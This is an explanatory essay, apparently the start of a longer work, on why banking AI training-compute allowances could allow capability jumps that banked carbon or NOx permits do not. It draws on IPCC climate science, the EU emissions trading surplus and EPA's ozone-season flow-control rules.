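# Why saved-up AI training allowances can produce capability jumps when saved-up emissions permits do not

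## What banking is, and the argument against it for AI training

In a permit scheme, banking means saving an unused allowance for a later period. An allowance is a right to do a set amount of something the government wants to limit. In a carbon market, it is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Most carbon markets let firms bank allowances. Some proposals would similarly limit the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) by issuing allowances for the computing used to train AI models, and anyone drafting such a rule must decide whether to let developers bank them.

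Suppose two AI developers each receive an allowance of $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations a year for three years. Developer A trains one model a year with its full allowance. Developer B saves its allowance for two years, then uses all $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a single model in the third. Both stay within the rules and use the same total, but B's model takes three times as much computing as any of A's, and B trains no intermediate models first. A regulator has good reason to prefer A's behaviour if harm depends on the most capable model anyone has built, but would have none if harm were proportional to the total number of operations.

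### Why emissions schemes let firms save

In a cap-and-trade scheme, the government caps the total emissions of all the covered firms and issues allowances up to that total. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs several such schemes for air pollution, and its *Key Terms* defines an allowance as "a limited authorization to emit a specific quantity" of a pollutant. In the agency's Acid Rain Program, one allowance covers one ton of sulphur dioxide. A power plant that holds an allowance can use it, sell it or bank it, according to EPA's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*. Plants that can cut their emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to plants that can't, so the same total cut costs less.

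Banking lets firms shift emissions cuts between years, as trading lets them shift cuts between firms. *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a design handbook from the World Bank and the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments on emissions trading, gives the standard reasons for it. A firm can make its cuts in the years when they cost least. A firm that expects a tighter cap will cut early and save the unused allowances. Prices also move less, because firms buy allowances to save when they are cheap and use their savings when they are expensive. The effect on early cuts can be large. In the first phase of the Acid Rain Program, plants emitted nearly 30 percent less than their allowances permitted and banked the difference, according to *Frequent Questions*, an archived EPA page.

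According to the World Bank and ICAP handbook, banking "enables reductions in emissions today in exchange for increased emissions later". ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023) warns that heavy reliance on saved allowances can push emissions above the ideal level in a scheme's later phases. Banking can also raise a scheme's total emissions, because some of the saved allowances would otherwise have expired unused. The total still cannot exceed the sum of the yearly caps.

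Regulators accept this trade when the date of an emission matters little. *Marketable Permits* (2017), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists conditions that make tradable permits more likely to suit a problem. One is that the overall level of an activity matters more than who does it or where. For banking, the overall level must also matter more than when the activity happens. Carbon dioxide comes close to meeting this condition, since a tonne emitted a few years sooner or later adds nearly the same amount to long-run warming.

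### What a limit on AI training would limit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a key determinant of what a model can do. Regulators like it because they can count it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, compares it to carbon measured at the smokestack, because cloud providers already log usage by the hour, whereas judging a model's abilities involves opinion. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

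The frontier is the capability of the most capable model at a given time. Training weaker models does not raise it, no matter how many there are or how much compute they use.

Most published limits on training are fixed ceilings, which prohibit training a model with more than a set number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name such numbers, and their outright prohibitions start at anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. A growth cap instead lets the permitted level rise, but only at a set pace.

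The case for a growth cap is that people need time at each level of capability to test the models, build defences against misuse and do safety research on systems close to the dangerous ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes this case. The group wants to moderate when AIs above a given capability level arrive, mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, though it also mentions safeguards against catastrophic misuse and time to find answers to job losses. In its view, a month gained late in the process is worth much more than a month gained early, because by then the danger of going too fast is greater and the AIs can help with the safety work. A developer that jumps over the levels just below the dangerous one therefore skips the months that the cap was meant to provide.

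Legislators can write a growth cap in two ways, and only one lets developers bank unused compute for later. The first limits the size of each training run and raises that limit every year. A developer that stays under the limit one year gains no right to exceed it the next. The second gives each developer a yearly compute allowance to divide among its training runs, and developers can save what they don't use unless the rules make it lapse. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) mentions caps with a budget that resets at regular intervals, and a true reset would leave developers nothing to carry over.

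The permit proposals for AI do not settle whether developers should be able to save training allowances. Christoph wants tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, with a cap on the compute available in each period and easier terms for developers that show stronger safeguards, but does not discuss whether unused permits carry over. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, let companies save allowances for future use, but their cap covers inference (running models after training), and their concerns are energy use, emissions and the exclusion of smaller players. Energy use and emissions add up over time much as carbon does, so saving allowances does little harm there. A third scheme, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), would auction permits to build computing hardware and robots, which limits the machines but not how much of their time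 goes to training.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case against banking for AI training runs as follows.

1. The harm from carbon dioxide depends on the total emitted.
2. So moving emissions from one year to another changes the harm little, and banking is close to harmless.
3. Much of the risk from AI depends on the frontier, which the most capable model sets.
4. A developer that has saved its training allowance can spend all of it on one run.
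5. So banking can bring about the jump in capability that a growth cap exists to prevent.

The difference between carbon and AI in these steps comes down to two functions. Let $e_t$ be the quantity used in year $t$: tonnes emitted for carbon, operations for AI, where each developer makes at most one training run a year. Let $h$ be any function that rises as its input rises. Harm by total is

$$H = h\Big(\sum_t e_t\Big)$$

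and harm by peak is

$$H = h\Big(\max_t e_t\Big).$$

Harm by total depends only on the sum over all the years, so moving quantities between years doesn't affect it. Moving them can affect harm by peak, which depends only on the largest single year. Developers A and B each use three units in total (one unit is a year's allowance), so their harm by total is the same, but A's peak is one unit and B's is three.

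The effect of a banking clause shows up in the same notation. Write $a_t$ for the allowance issued in year $t$. Without banking, a developer must keep $e_t \le a_t$ every year. With banking, it must only keep its running total within the running total of its allowances:

$$\sum_{s \le t} e_s \le \sum_{s \le t} a_s \quad \text{for every year } t.$$

The cumulative limit is the same in both cases. What disappears is the limit on any single year. With a constant allowance $a$, the largest possible run without banking is $a$, while a developer that has saved everything since the first year can make a run of $Ta$ in year $T$. (How large the jump becomes when the allowance itself grows each year is a separate calculation.)

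Trading allowances has a similar effect to banking them. The frontier depends on the best model any developer has, so it can jump when one developer buys other developers' allowances as well as when it saves its own. If ten developers sell their allowances to an eleventh, that developer can make a run eleven times the normal size in the first year, without any banking. California and Québec already limit how many allowances one firm may hold, to stop any firm from cornering the market. A compute scheme would need holding limits to prevent capability jumps, even if no firm could corner the market.

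Harm by peak also ignores how suddenly a developer reaches its peak. The formula assigns equal harm to a developer that climbs through one, two and three units and a developer that waits and goes straight to three, because both have the same maximum. There are therefore two objections to banking. The first is that saved allowance raises the peak above the regulator's limit for that year, which the formula covers. The second is that reaching a level suddenly is worse than reaching it gradually. This depends on a separate claim about what people do with the time between levels, and it can be false even where harm by peak holds.

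### Which steps depend on facts and which on drafting

No regulator can change how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so step 1 is an empirical claim that climate scientists can test. Step 2 follows from it by arithmetic, as long as the cap covers the same emissions every year.

The claim that AI risk follows the frontier is also empirical, and much less settled. Some harms from AI do accumulate, and a flood of fraudulent messages from mediocre models may do more damage than one excellent model in a laboratory. The operations that a rule can count are also a stand-in for risk, and Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses operation counts despite stating a preference for limits based on the finished system's capabilities. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for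 AI Governance* warns that training compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can cut the amount a developer needs, so a threshold serves as a filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny.

The argument also has an unstated empirical assumption, that a bigger run produces a better model. Otherwise, spending saved allowance on one run would not produce a jump in capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support. It finds that the length of task a model can complete rises with training compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in a roughly straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. Comparing models within a family is a fairly clean test of size, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer goes far beyond its previous largest run.

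Whether a developer can use its savings on one run (step 4) depends mostly on how the rule is written. It can under a compute pool with banking, but not under a limit on each run. Removing banking from the pool's rules is not enough to prevent it, though. Firms must account for their emissions at the end of each compliance period, and ICAP points out that a long period works like unlimited banking and borrowing (using next period's allowance now) within that period. If a rule gave developers a three-year pool and checked it only once, B could do exactly what it did in the example, or do it in the first year.

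An allowance is only a legal right, so B also needs the chips to use it. B could either run its existing chips for longer or get more of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sees economic reasons why runs of more than about nine months are sub-optimal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models installed computing capacity as doubling every six months, and at that rate capacity triples in under ten months. If a rule limits training but not data centre construction, a developer that waits two years is unlikely to be held back by hardware. AI Futures Project worries about the same build-up under international agreements. It calls compute that nobody is using to advance capabilities "dry tinder", which could feed a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

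Of the published work on this subject, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* comes closest to the AI half of the argument. It defines "overhang" as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. The essay discusses ceilings on training, not saved permits, and holds that overhang does no harm under a stable policy that nobody can evade, because developers never get to use it. Banking lets developers use the overhang on a date they choose, even if the rule is never repealed or evaded.

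AI Impacts also gives the best reason to think the jump would be smaller than the arithmetic implies. A developer learns from each run, so a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP goes better if the same developer made one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. New models also tend to bring in revenue and investment, and a developer that releases nothing for two years forgoes some of both. Developer B's third-year model would probably be worse than one A could build with the same $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations after two years of practice, but it could still be well ahead of the model A's own allowance permits.

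## Carbon dioxide: why moving a tonne in time changes little

Global temperature rises in near proportion to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have emitted, and when they emitted it makes little difference. If that is right, a power company that banks an allowance in 2026 and uses it in 2036 will leave the planet about as warm in the 2050s as if it had used the allowance immediately.

### Why warming follows the total

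CO2 lasts a long time in the air. Plants, soils and oceans have absorbed about 56 percent of human CO2 emissions over the past six decades, and the rest has stayed in the atmosphere, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021). The summary is part of the latest assessment of climate physics by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Methane, another greenhouse gas, lasts only about ten years, so the warming from a tonne of it depends heavily on when someone releases it.

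After a burst of CO2 emissions, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon and the amount left in the air slowly falls. On its own, this would cool the planet. But the ocean also absorbs heat, including more than 90 percent of the extra heat that has built up since the 1970s, and while the water is still cold it keeps the air above it cooler. As the water warms, it takes up less heat and the surface gets hotter. The two effects nearly cancel out because the same slow mixing of surface water into the deep controls both. The IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks* reports that the temperature takes about ten years to respond to a burst of 100 billion tonnes of carbon. The temperature then stays roughly level for decades to centuries.

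The warming from an extra tonne also depends little on how much CO2 the air already holds, because opposing effects largely offset each other. Each additional tonne in the air traps a bit less heat than the one before. But as emissions add up, the ocean absorbs carbon and heat less effectively, so more of each new tonne stays in the air and more of the trapped heat stays at the surface.

The same reasoning works in symbols. Let $R(k)$ be the warming that one tonne causes $k$ years after its emission, and $e_s$ the tonnes emitted in year $s$. The temperature rise in year $t$ is the sum over all past emissions:

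$$T_t = \sum_{s \le t} e_s\, R(t-s)$$

If $R$ climbs to some level $\kappa$ within about ten years and stays there, every tonne older than that counts the same, and

$$T_t \approx \kappa \sum_{s \le t} e_s.$$

Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide ten years later lowers the temperature a little for the next decade or two and then makes almost no difference. The harm depends mainly on total emissions, even if the last half-degree of warming does far more damage than the first.

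The cancellation is approximate, and the IPCC chapter uses a 2017 analysis by MacDougall to explain why. Timing would make no difference only if carbon split between air and ocean in exactly the same ratio as heat splits between space and ocean. The closer the two ratios are, the less timing matters.

### How much warming per tonne

Climate scientists call $\kappa$ the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. The IPCC credits several 2009 papers with establishing that it is nearly constant. In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009) combined climate models with observations and estimated $\kappa$ at 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. That is roughly 0.27 to 0.57°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2. In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon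 emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009) ran simple climate models through a wide range of emission paths. They found that a trillion tonnes of carbon most likely leads to a peak warming of 2°C, and that this peak was "remarkably insensitive" to the timing of emissions or their peak rate.

The IPCC's current best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate would cause 1.08°C of warming. Allan and colleagues put human-caused warming by 2010–2019 at 1.07°C. The match is partly luck, since it depends on warming from other gases and cooling from air pollution having roughly cancelled.

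No newer assessment has replaced this figure. The World Climate Research Programme (2025) has begun one, but the scientists at its October meeting were still agreeing on how to define the quantity. The figure could be revised upwards. bne IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports a study that puts the short-term warming from a doubling of CO2 at 2.25°C, against the IPCC's 1.8°C. If the share of emissions that stays in the air is unchanged, the warming per tonne would also rise by a quarter, to about 0.56°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. That is still within the IPCC's range, and Gyuleva, one of the scientists behind the study, says the result needs confirming with other evidence.

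### Spending Europe's saved allowances

Firms in the European Union's Emissions Trading System, for example, have banked a large stock of unused allowances. The system covers power stations, factories, flights and shipping. Each year the European Commission calculates the surplus by subtracting emissions since 2008 from the allowances it has supplied since then. Its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives a surplus of 1,023,494,202 at the end of 2025, down from 1,148,049,585 a year earlier.

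Suppose firms used the whole surplus in a single year, on top of their normal emissions. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026), by a think tank that follows the scheme, estimates covered emissions of 1,139 million tonnes in 2025, so emissions would nearly double. The extra warming would be

$$1.02 \text{ billion tonnes} \times \frac{0.45\,^\circ\text{C}}{1{,}000 \text{ billion tonnes}} \approx 0.0005\,^\circ\text{C},$$

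with a likely range of 0.0003 to 0.0006°C. If firms used a tenth of the surplus each year for ten years instead, the extra warming would end up at the same 0.0005°C, because the sum is the same. The temperatures would differ by at most about 0.0004°C along the way, and the gap would close soon after the last tonne. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity is warming the planet by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, 0.0005°C takes about six days.

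The effect is tiny because the surplus is about one part in 2,300 of what people had already emitted by 2019. A quantity that small does very little harm whenever firms emit it, so the tiny effect doesn't prove that timing is irrelevant. Suppose instead that all the world's governments ran a joint scheme, and firms saved allowances for 367 billion tonnes of CO2, about 15 percent of emissions up to 2019. Using them would warm the planet by about 0.17°C, which is serious. A few decades later, the warming would be nearly the same whether firms had used the allowances in one year or over ten.

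In Europe the total isn't quite fixed, because the EU runs a Market Stability Reserve that takes allowances out of future auctions when the surplus is above 833 million. Between September 2026 and August 2027 it will take 190 million, exactly the excess over that threshold. At the current surplus, then, each extra allowance that firms save removes one from the auctions. Since 2023 the EU has voided whatever the reserve holds above 400 million, and by the end of 2024 it had voided 3.2 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*.

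So a European firm that banks an allowance can cause the EU to cancel another, which lowers total emissions. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations. The reserve would keep the allowances, and could release 100 million a year if the surplus fell below 400 million. That would bring the scheme closer to the textbook case, in which banking changes when emissions happen without changing the total.

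### Where timing still matters

In *Is the climate-carbon cycle response to CO2 emissions path dependent?*, Zickfeld, Arora and Gillett tested how much the timing of emissions matters by putting the same total into a Canadian model of the climate and carbon cycle along several paths. The total was 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly four times what people emitted between 1850 and 2019. In one run, emissions kept rising until they reached the total, then stopped abruptly. In another, they peaked in 2060 and fell slowly to zero by 2270. In an overshoot run, emissions exceeded the total, and CO2 was then removed from the air to come back down to it. The most extreme run put all the carbon into the pre-industrial atmosphere at once.

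By 2400 these paths had reached the same temperature, rainfall, CO2 concentration and ocean acidity. Sea level still differed, because deep water takes centuries to warm and expand. Peak temperature was about the same on every path except the overshoot. The timing of emissions did affect peak CO2 concentration, peak ocean acidity and the peak effect on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north.

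Herrington and Zickfeld (2014), in *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response over a broad range*, repeated the exercise with 24 scenarios and totals from 1,275 to 5,275 billion tonnes of carbon. At every total, the climate a century or more after emissions stopped was roughly independent of the path. Warming per tonne was constant up to about 1,500 billion tonnes, lower beyond that, and somewhat lower when emissions were faster. The exception was again the overturning circulation, whose peak response depended strongly on the rate of emission.

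The overturning result is the best evidence that the harm from carbon depends on more than total emissions, since a fast release could disturb the currents more than a slow one. But the savings from a single scheme are too small to have much of this effect. Forster and colleagues put world greenhouse gas emissions at 54.6 billion tonnes a year, measured as CO2, so spending the whole European surplus in one year would raise them by about 2 percent. The effect on ocean acidity would be similarly small, because the surplus would add at most 0.13 parts per million to an atmosphere that held 410 parts per million in 2019, even if land and sea absorbed none of it.

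Overshoot is a larger exception, but banking alone doesn't cause it. Since firms can never emit more than the allowances issued so far permit, banking delays warming and cannot push total emissions above their final value. To overshoot, the world has to emit more than its budget and then remove CO2 from the air.

When that happens, removing a tonne does not quite undo the effect of emitting one. In one set of experiments that the IPCC chapter cites, warming per tonne of net emissions was about 10 percent higher after the switch from emitting to removing. In another, with an overshoot of up to about 300 billion tonnes of carbon, the emissions path made no difference. The models disagree, and the IPCC has low confidence that warming stays proportional to cumulative net emissions once removals have gone on for more than half a century. Some damage also outlasts the overshoot. Sea level would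 take several centuries to millennia to start falling, even with large removals.

Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 5* gives best estimates of 1.5°C for warm-water corals and northern permafrost, 1.6°C for sea ice in the Barents Sea and 2.0°C for mountain glaciers, all with wide ranges. As long as nobody removes CO2 from the air, whether the world crosses a temperature threshold depends largely on total emissions, and when it does so depends on their timing. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, and using all of Europe's surplus permits at once would bring forward the crossing of 1.5°C by about six days.

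Economists discount later harm, counting it as smaller than the same harm today, and this makes a bigger proportional difference. Delaying a tonne by ten years avoids roughly ten years of the warming it causes and changes little after that. If the tonne did the same damage every year for ever, and a government discounted at 2 percent a year, those ten years would account for about 18 percent of its total discounted harm. The share would be smaller if the yearly damage grew as the world warmed. Either way, a firm that banks a permit and emits the tonne later reduces its discounted harm.

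These exceptions limit the claim that moving a tonne in time changes little, but they don't overturn it. For long-run temperature, the claim holds closely without overshoot, and to within about 10 percent in the worse overshoot experiments. It's weaker for sea level, ocean acidity and the Atlantic currents. The designers of a global scheme that let firms save up decades of allowances would need to take those effects seriously, but for a scheme the size of Europe's they're too small to justify a ban on banking.

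### What it would take to move the total

Even the largest emitter can do little to change the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere. Warming the planet by 0.1°C takes about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, which is nearly 200 years of emissions from every installation, ship and flight in the European scheme at the 2025 level. If one company bought the entire European surplus and used it all in one afternoon, the planet would warm by the same 0.0005°C. The EU may have other reasons to stop a company from cornering the market, but it doesn't need to do so to protect the climate from a sudden jump.

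Banking CO2 allowances is safe because the existing stock of CO2 is huge, the harm depends on total emissions over time, and no single emitter can change that total by much. Few other harms share this combination of features. The IPCC notes that for short-lived gases such as methane, warming follows annual emissions more closely than the running total, so saving allowances for a big release would cause a temporary spike in warming. Smog-forming gases do their harm within days, and summer ozone schemes have needed stricter rules for saved allowances.

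## Summer ozone pollution: emissions permits where timing did matter

EPA has run permit schemes for power plants with two different rules for saved allowances. In the Acid Rain Program, a plant can save a sulphur dioxide allowance and use it later to cover a full ton. In the summer schemes for nitrogen oxides, which covered many of the same plants, some saved allowances counted for only half a ton. The rules differed because the two pollutants do harm in different ways.

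### Why a dirty summer costs more than a clean one saves

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when power plants, factories and vehicles burn fuel. In warm, sunny weather they react with gases called volatile organic compounds to make ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone aggravates asthma, contributes to permanent lung damage and reduces crop yields. Many of the health effects follow short, high exposures, according to the Ozone Transport Commission's *NOx Budget Program* (2003), a progress report from a body of northeastern states. The federal air-quality standard therefore limits the average ozone concentration over eight hours.

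Ozone does its damage summer by summer, so the harm over several years is the sum of each summer's harm:

$$H = \sum_t h(e_t)$$

If every ton did the same damage, $h$ would be a straight line and moving a ton between summers would not change total damage. The total does change if damage rises faster than emissions. Suppose a region issues 100 units of allowances each summer and damage grows with the square of emissions. Two summers at 100 units do $10{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 20{,}000$ units of damage. If firms save 40 units from the first summer and use them in the second, emissions are 60 and then 140, and the damage is $3{,}600 + 19{,}600 = 23{,}200$, which is 16 percent more from the same total emissions. The cleaner air in the first summer only partly offsets the extra damage in the second.

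Firms are also likely to use their saved permits at the worst time. In a hot summer, people run their air conditioners more, so power plants burn more fuel just when the weather is turning NOx into ozone.

### How the discount worked

Congress created the Ozone Transport Commission in 1990 to help states in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic deal with ozone that drifts across state lines. Its trading scheme, the NOx Budget Program, began in May 1999 and covered more than 1,000 large boilers, turbines and similar units. The states set a budget (their name for the cap) of 219,000 tons for each ozone season, from May to September. The same units had emitted about 473,000 tons in the 1990 season.

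The states let firms bank allowances but worried that firms might use too many in one season. They therefore adopted progressive flow control, which EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) describes. After each season, EPA added up all the saved allowances in the region, known as the bank. If the bank was no more than 10 percent of the region's budget, plants could use all their savings at full value the next season. If it was larger, only part of each plant's savings kept its full value, and the plant had to surrender two of the remaining allowances for each ton they covered.

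Write $C$ for the season's budget and $B$ for the bank. When $B$ is above $0.1C$, the share of savings that keeps its full value is

$$r = \frac{0.1\,C}{B}$$

and a plant with $b$ saved allowances can use them to cover

$$r b + \frac{(1-r)\,b}{2} = \frac{b\,(1+r)}{2} \text{ tons.}$$

EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program Report* (2008) works through the figures for the 2008 season, when a larger scheme had already taken over the rule. The budget was 527,501 tons and the bank was 236,584 allowances, or 45 percent of the budget. That gives $r = 52{,}750 / 236{,}584 = 0.22$. A plant with 1,000 saved allowances could use 220 of them at full value. The other 780 would cover 390 tons, for a total of 610 tons.

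The discount applied only when a plant used saved allowances to cover its own emissions. A plant could sell them without penalty, and allowances issued for the current season always counted in full.

The rule made plants use more allowances per ton when they drew heavily on the bank, but it did not cap the extra emissions. If every plant had used all its savings in 2008, the savings would have covered $(B + 0.1C)/2$, or about 144,700 tons, on top of the budget. Emissions could have exceeded the budget by 27 percent, compared with 45 percent without the discount. A bigger bank would have allowed a bigger overshoot, because each additional saved allowance still covered half a ton.

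The states picked 10 percent after estimating how much extra fossil-fuel power the region might need if nuclear plants shut down for part of a season. When EPA designed the larger program in the late 1990s, it considered instead limiting how many allowances each plant could bank, or setting a separate discount for each plant based on the allowances it had banked. It kept the regional version because that preserved the incentive to cut emissions early and let the northeastern plants continue under the same rules.

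### What firms did with their savings

Before the first season, firms feared a shortage and bid the price of allowances above $7,000 a ton. By the end of 1999 it was below $1,000. Plants emitted less than the budget in every season from 1999 to 2002, and the bank grew from 43,585 allowances to 94,163, which was over 40 percent of a year's budget. The discount therefore applied every season from 2000, and the share of saved allowances that kept their full value fell from 50 percent to 36 percent and then 27 percent.

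Firms still surrendered about 26,500 allowances at the two-for-one rate, even though the region had allowances to spare. EPA traced about 90 percent of these to the scheme's coming end. The states had decided that some older allowances would be worthless after 2002, so using them at half value was better than losing them. The other 2,600 or so made up less than 0.5 percent of all the allowances that firms surrendered from 2000 to 2002. Firms probably used most of these at the two-for-one rate out of convenience or inexperience with the market. Half of these transactions involved six allowances or fewer.

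The discount did lower the price of saved allowances, which sold for about $150 to $250 less than current ones. EPA gives the example of a plant that is one ton short and holds two saved allowances. If current allowances cost $1,000, the plant could sell both saved ones for $750 to $850 each, buy a current one and have $500 to $700 left over.

In 2003 EPA's larger NOx Budget Trading Program replaced the commission's scheme, eventually covering 20 states and the District of Columbia. EPA required participating states to limit the use of saved allowances once the bank passed 10 percent, and the discount applied in every season from 2005 to 2008. The figures below come from EPA's yearly reports: *NOx Budget Trading Program* for 2005, *NOx Budget Trading Program* (2007) for 2006, EPA (2008) for 2007, and EPA (2009) for 2008.

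| Season | Bank at the start | Share at full value | Emissions (tons) | Compared with the season's allowances | Extra allowances surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 208,000 | 25% | 529,830 | about 9,000 above | 4,168 |
| 2006 | 195,321 | 27% | 491,483 | almost 24,000 below | 1,950 |
| 2007 | 217,396 | 24% | 506,312 | almost 28,000 below | 2,626 |
| 2008 | 236,584 | 22% | 481,420 | 47,033 below | 1,329 |

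Each extra allowance corresponds to one ton that a plant covered at the discounted rate. Over the four seasons, plants covered about 10,000 of 2 million tons this way, or 0.5 percent.

In 2005, plants burned about 7 percent more fuel than the year before and emitted about 1.7 percent more than the season's allowances, drawing on the bank to cover the difference. Firms also had a reason to use one class of saved allowances, which was due to expire that autumn. Allowance prices then fell from about $2,725 a ton at the start of 2006 to $592 in November 2008, as the bank grew and emissions dropped.

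EPA concluded in its 2004 paper that flow control "had little impact on emission levels" in the northeastern scheme and little effect on the market. It would not credit the rule with keeping emissions under the budget, because too many other factors were also affecting emissions. Later seasons support that caution, since firms were installing equipment and saving allowances in expectation of tighter limits and had little wish to spend the bank. Because there was never a rush to spend it, we can't tell from the record whether a two-for-one rate would have stopped one.

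### The days a seasonal limit misses

Emissions can stay within the seasonal budget and still be very high on some days. Between 31 July and 4 August 2006, daily emissions peaked at 4,945 tons, against a season average of about 3,200, according to EPA. Neither the cap nor the discount limits emissions on any single day, a point critics raised against flow control. Peak daily emissions did fall along with the average as plants installed controls. In the commission's states, the highest daily emissions in 2002 were nearly 30 percent below those of 1997 and 1998.

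EPA also funded research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "smarter trading", in which the number of allowances a plant surrenders per ton would depend on forecasts of weather and air chemistry. In a simulated five-day ozone episode, raising the price of NOx cut the highest eight-hour ozone readings by 1 to 9 parts per billion and raised generating costs by 10 to 30 percent during those hours. EPA described these results as preliminary. This approach is more precise than flow control, which bases its discount on the size of the bank regardless of the weather.

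### Saved allowances after flow control

Regulators could shrink the bank when one scheme replaced another. When the northeastern scheme ended, the states retired all its allowances, and holders of the 94,163 saved allowances got shares of a new pool of only about 25,000.

When the Clean Air Interstate Rule replaced the NOx Budget Trading Program in 2009, EPA carried 275,367 saved allowances into the new scheme, equal to nearly half of its first-year cap of 580,000 tons. EPA also dropped flow control, which could require firms to use two saved allowances for each ton of emissions. Firms could now use saved allowances one for one, with no time limit.

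Later rules replaced that scheme. EPA (2021) created a new summer trading programme for power plants in 12 states. The Good Neighbor Plan followed in March 2023 and covered 23 states, according to Slaughter (2023), in *Summary of EPA's Final Rule*, a memo for public power companies. The plan took a blunter approach to saved allowances, which EPA called bank recalibration. Each year from 2024, EPA would shrink every account in proportion so that the bank was at most 21 percent of that season's budgets, falling to 10.5 percent from 2030. This limits any rush, since plants that used every saved allowance at once could exceed the budget by no more than 21 percent. Applied to the 2008 figures, the 21 percent limit would have cut the bank from 236,584 allowances to about 111,000.

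In June 2024 the Supreme Court blocked EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had asked for a stay. The dispute was about whether the plan still made sense with fewer states in it, not about banking. The Court found that EPA had probably not dealt adequately with comments on the proposal (EPA 2024), and in September the federal appeals court in Washington sent the record back to the agency. That November, EPA's *Federal Good Neighbor Plan for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality* (2024) suspended the plan's requirements in 11 states. Earlier court orders had led EPA to suspend them in the other 12, so by the end of 2024 the plan was on hold in all 23 states. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the plan.

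### What a saved allowance should be worth

A banking rule sets an exchange rate between years, and the right rate depends on how much harm a ton does in each. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, study a pollutant that does harm both through its accumulated stock and through each period's emissions. They show that a regulator can reach the best path by choosing the right total and the right exchange rate for banking and borrowing. One for one is close to right for carbon dioxide, where timing matters little. It is wrong for a pollutant whose damage climbs steeply with the current level, because a ton moved from a good season to a bad one does more harm. Under flow control, regulators set the rate at two for one, a round number, without trying to measure the actual difference in harm.

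A two-for-one rate would be a poor fit for AI training. In the opening example, two developers each get one unit of allowance a year. If B saves for two years, the bank is two units and the third year's total budget is also two, so $r = 0.1$. B's savings are then worth 1.1 units, and its third-year run is 2.1 units instead of 3. That is a smaller run, but still more than double the yearly allowance.

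The 10 percent trigger fits AI training even worse. EPA could look at the region's total because the region's plants make the smog together, and one plant's savings hardly matter. The capability frontier depends on a single model. If ten developers each receive one unit a year and only one of them saves, after a year the bank is exactly 10 percent of the next year's budget, so the discount doesn't apply and that developer can double its run at full value. A compute scheme would need a limit or discount based on each developer's own savings, which is closer to the options EPA turned down. Its designers should also expect firms to use whatever the rule allows, because an AI developer may well want the largest run it can get, whereas a power company has no reason to use its whole bank in one summer for its own sake.

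AI training also differs from ozone pollution in how long its effects last. Ozone clears within days, so a summer of high emissions does not raise ozone levels the next summer. A trained model remains, and a jump in capability can raise the level of risk in every later year. Penalties imposed afterward are therefore less effective for AI. A plant that ran short in the NOx Budget Trading Program gave up three of the next season's allowances for each missing ton, which made the following summer cleaner. An AI regulator could cut a developer's next allowance in the same way, but the developer would still have the model.

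## A yearly growth line for training runs: the 0.2 orders of magnitude proposal

Penalties come too late, so a growth cap needs a limit that developers can check before they start a training run. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed one that fits in a single formula. Nardo posted the proposal on the online forum LessWrong on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and called on all nations, organisations and individuals to hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 to 2050. Since $10^{0.2} \approx 1.58$, the largest run could grow by up to about 58 percent a year.

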